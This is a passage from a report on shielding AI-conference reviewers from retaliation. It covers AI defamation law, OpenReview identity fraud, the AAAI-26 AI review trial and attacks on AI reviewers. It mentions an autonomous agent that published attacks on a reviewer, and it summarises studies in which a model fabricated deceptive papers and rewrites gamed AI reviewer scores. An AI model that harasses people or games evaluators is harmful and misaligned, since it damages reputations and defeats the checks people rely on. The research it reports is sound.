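Courts can punish people who have no interest in publishing at a conference. In the United States, someone suing for defamation must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact to someone else, was at fault, and caused damage. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* points out that this test assumes an identifiable human speaker. If an AI system produced the statement, a court has to decide whether the publisher is the system's owner, its developer or whoever deployed it.

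The degree of fault a victim must prove depends on who the victim is. Public figures must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for the truth. For private individuals, publishing an unverified AI-generated statement could count as negligence, according to The Daily Record (2025). Most PhD students who review papers are presumably private individuals, so an operator who lets an agent write about people without checking its posts may be taking a legal risk.

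The best-known ruling came from a very different situation, in which the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was involved in embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show any damages (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

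Only the journalist had seen the claim. He had already seen several warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and he concluded that the claim was false. An agent's blog post can reach many people who have seen no such warnings. Tedone thinks the real test for courts may come from false statements that spread more widely and do more damage.

Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google is closer to that. Google's AI search summaries wrongly stated that the Minnesota solar contractor had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales practices, and customers cancelled their contracts. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) says the company has a good chance of winning, because it only has to prove negligence and can count the contracts it lost. A reviewer could rarely show that they lost a job because of a post, although the article says private claimants do not always have to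 prove financial loss.

The article also explains that US courts ask whether a statement would reasonably appear to assert an objective fact. A claim that a reviewer took a bribe would clearly meet that test. Calling a reviewer prejudiced or insecure, as MJ Rathbun did with Shambaugh, may be harder to sue over.

A victim could also try to sue the company behind the language model. Section 230, a US federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post, but according to UK Human Rights Blog, it is unlikely to cover text written by an AI company's own program. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in the magazine Reason that immunity would leave victims of AI libel with nobody to sue. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so it might be difficult to find out which one produced the attack.

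### The UK, the EU and the problem of finding the operator

In England and Wales, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the victim's reputation. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) found no UK judgment on AI-generated defamation, and in July 2026 Tedone still considered it unclear who counts as the publisher. In *AI liability in defamation Part 2*, English (2025) thinks a platform that deploys an AI system and controls what it publishes could be directly liable. She expects an honest opinion defence to fail if the AI invented its claims, because an AI cannot prove that it believed them.

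A reviewer may benefit more from having the post removed than from winning damages. Under UK law, victims must normally sue the original author, but the website hosting the post may become liable if nobody can identify or reach that author. English explains that a website can protect itself by promptly removing defamatory material after a complaint. The website therefore has a reason to act even if the operator remains anonymous, though removing the post does not remove copies elsewhere.

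Other laws may help too. Brabners' *3 potential ways generative AI could lead to defamation claims* says a chatbot's false accusation of sexual harassment could raise concerns under UK privacy, harassment and data protection law. In Canada, Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* suggests people might be liable if they give an autonomous agent goals or rules that make it more likely to defame someone. That could matter to an operator who tells an agent to have strong opinions and blog frequently.

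*The bot that bit back* (2026), a commentary on the matplotlib case by the Berlin research institute HIIG, explains that an agent is not a legal person in the EU, so nobody can hold the agent itself responsible. The more independently it acts, the harder it is to attribute its statements to a human. HIIG suggests it may be better to hold people responsible for creating or operating a system that can cause harm than for each statement it produces. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of some general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, but several parties might share responsibility for a customised agent.

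A reviewer would have to identify the operator before suing, and UK claimants have only one year from publication to bring a case. A public case would probably also confirm that they had reviewed the paper. Someone the attacker had wrongly identified as the reviewer would have less to lose by suing.

### How 94 fake reviewers got into OpenReview

Both bans and lawsuits work better if the names on accounts are real. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 reviewer and meta-reviewer profiles that used false identities. OpenReview's staff found them during long investigations at several AI conferences, from February to April 2024 and again in April 2025. Shah and colleagues, who work for OpenReview or sit on its board, do not explain what first made the staff suspicious.

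The fraud exploited the way conferences recruit reviewers. A dishonest researcher volunteered under another researcher's name, listing that person's employer and publications but an email address the impostor controlled. The program chairs accepted the volunteer, who appeared qualified. The impostor then bid to review their own paper, or adjusted the fake profile so that the assignment software would match it to the paper, and wrote a favourable review. Some people created several fake profiles to improve their chances, and others arranged with a partner to review each other's papers.

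OpenReview had verified an email address for each of the 94 profiles by sending it a link. Of these, 92 belonged to respected universities and two to institutions that no longer existed. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so an impostor could create one resembling the name of someone else there. Conferences that reuse their reviewer lists may then invite the same impostor every year.

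These people wanted to get papers accepted, not to hurt reviewers, but the same trick could help an operator with a grievance. Reviewers can read each other's comments in private discussions and may learn each other's identities at an online meeting. An impostor assigned to their own paper could therefore find out who wanted to reject it without analysing anyone's writing.

Shah and colleagues recommend several checks, some of which OpenReview has already introduced:

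- Reviewers could prove that they wrote their earlier papers by using the same email address or account, or by logging in through ORCID, a service that gives researchers a permanent identifier. ORCID does not verify identities itself, so its value depends on the link to published work.
- An established researcher could vouch for a newcomer, with consequences for both if the newcomer commits fraud.
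- Platforms could look closely at profiles created just before a deadline, merge duplicates, and compare internet addresses or browser details.
- Universities could monitor the extra email addresses people create and help platforms confirm who owns them.

### What verified names would change

Verification would make bans harder to avoid. A banned person could not simply open another account, and someone who wanted to post reviewers' names on hundreds of papers, as one user did at ICLR, would need an account connected to a real identity. If an agent attacked a reviewer, the conference would also have a verified author to question.

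Matplotlib requires a person to take part in every contribution. This rule kept MJ Rathbun's code out but did not prevent the agent's attack. Similarly, a conference can refuse an unverified paper, but an attacker can email a reviewer or write a blog post without a conference account. An operator could also get around this check by paying a real researcher to submit the paper.

Identity checks are hardest on honest people with few connections. Shah and colleagues found that a surprising number of legitimate users have no institutional email address and that others prefer not to use one. There is also no agreed list of trustworthy institutions. A newcomer may have no earlier papers to verify their identity, and an independent researcher may not know anyone who will vouch for them. If conferences punish people for vouching for a fraudster, established researchers will probably become more reluctant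 to vouch for strangers.

Verification could also make a future leak worse, because copies of identity documents or browser records would give an attacker more to steal. The November 2025 fault exposed names that OpenReview already held. A conference that mainly wants to discourage retaliation could require more verification from authors than from reviewers, or check each document once and then delete it.

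### The AAAI-26 trial of AI reviews

When an AI system writes a review, a rejected author has no person to identify and no career to damage. If an AI system had replaced one of the four reviewers of every paper at ICLR 2026, the number of pairings of a human reviewer with a rejected paper would have fallen from roughly 33,600 to about 25,200.

The largest test of such reviews took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation, and each paper still had at least two human reviewers in the first round. The trial therefore did not reduce anyone's exposure, but it tested whether the reviews were good enough to be useful.

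The system examined each paper in five steps, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to check calculations. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. People inspected reviews that an automatic check had flagged. The whole job took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered.

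Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses about AI and human reviews. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in finding technical errors, where AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale. The AI reviews were worse at separating serious problems from minor ones and contained more technical mistakes. Reviewers and chairs agreed in almost half of their responses that the AI had missed something a human would probably have noticed, and reported in only 13.8% that it had changed their opinion of the paper.

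These results come from the team that built the system, and answering was voluntary. Authors were more enthusiastic than the committee members who had to use the reviews. In a separate test, the team inserted 783 errors into published papers. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to the same kind of model.

### Fooling an AI reviewer

Where AI does the reviewing, dishonest operators can tailor papers to the software instead of threatening people. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote papers about experiments that had never happened. It used five kinds of deception, such as claiming huge improvements, choosing weak methods for comparison, or hiding a gap in a proof. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers.

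Jiang and colleagues used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set two pass marks. They set the stricter one so that the AI reviewers would accept about the same share of papers as ICLR had, 32%, and the slightly lower one at the point where a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by humans. Papers that claimed huge improvements passed the stricter mark 67% of the time and the lower one 82%. Papers with selective comparisons passed least often, at 32% and 49%.

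The 82% figure is uncertain. It comes from the October 2025 preprint, but the abstract of the July 2026 ACL version gives the highest acceptance rate as 18% and doesn't explain the change. Both versions report that the AI reviewers often noticed signs of dishonesty but still gave the paper a passing score. In the preprint, asking them to look for fabrication made them raise more concerns but also accept more papers.

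These simple reviewers read each paper once and could not run code, and newer models may do better. But in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) put logical flaws into papers and found no significant effect on the reviews that several automatic systems produced.

An operator can also raise an honest paper's score without improving the research. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 papers from ICLR 2026, using each paper's first AI review but no new experiments. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most changes were stylistic, such as more cautious or emphatic wording, but some added interpretations that the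 results did not support.

An increase of 0.45 points could matter for a paper near the cut-off, though it would not rescue a terrible one. It would also be easy to repeat. Human reviewers have different tastes, so a paper that pleases one may not please the next, but Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. An operator could also test many versions privately before submitting.

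Baumann and colleagues also compared human and AI scores on 8,015 ICLR papers that had received both. When an accepted and a rejected paper were paired at random, the accepted one had the higher average human score about 82% of the time, and the higher AI score 71% of the time. This suggests that AI reviews are less informative, but the test is imperfect because ICLR's area chairs based their decisions partly on these scores and may have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated.

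### Why a person still has to answer for the decision

An author who believes an AI reviewer misread a proof needs someone who can check the complaint and change the decision. The conference that chose to use the AI reviewer would have to answer for its mistakes, because a program cannot take responsibility for them. Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping records of what the AI reviewer was given and what it produced. They also recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a conference accepts any paper that the AI reviewer flags for dishonesty.

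That senior person could then become the target. At AAAI-26, experienced committee members and area chairs made the recommendations after reading the human and AI reviews. If software replaced all the reviewers, the area chair might be the only person who had judged the paper. In that case, a rejected author would still not know the chair's name, but would know that only one person had opposed the paper.

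Full automation would also shift blame towards the program chairs who approved the system, and their names are already public. It might anger authors who expected a human reviewer. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

In two 2026 experiments, people still made the decisions. NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers to work alone, with a general AI assistant or with a more structured one, and asked area chairs to judge the reviews without knowing what help each reviewer had. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, showed AI reviews only to authors, after they had replied to their human reviewers. Both designs keep named people in the process, but the results could show which reviewing tasks software can safely take over.

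### Smaller measures

Some cheaper measures could make an individual reviewer harder to find or easier to help.

| Measure | What it could do | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue each decision and its reasons in the committee's name | Spread the blame and publish less of any one person's writing | No known case for decisions on papers, but ACL and NeurIPS issued their warnings about the leak collectively |
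| Offer a confidential way to report attacks | Let reviewers get help without revealing which paper they judged | NeurIPS 2025 gave a hotline address |
| Add chance to the assignment of reviewers | Make it harder for an impostor to get a particular paper | Some venues already do this |
| Refuse in every case to confirm or deny who reviewed a paper | Stop attackers from identifying the reviewer by elimination | No known public commitment |
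| Help reviewers ask websites to remove false posts | Save them from dealing with a hostile operator alone | ACL and NeurIPS did not offer this after the leak |

Support helps most when it is ready before an attack. ICLR sent reviewers information about support four days after learning of the leak, and by then people had already threatened some of them. A hotline also needs staff who know how to handle a report, for example by saving a copy of a post before the operator deletes it and warning the reviewer not to reply in public.

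Issuing decisions in the committee's name would take more work, because the committee would have to combine the reviews into one explanation. If it still included the original reviews, a rejected author would have just as much text to study. Authors would lose some detail and no longer see where reviewers disagreed. ICLR would have had to write 8,408 of these explanations for its rejected papers in 2026. A workshop with 40 submissions could write them by hand, although its website would still name the organisers.
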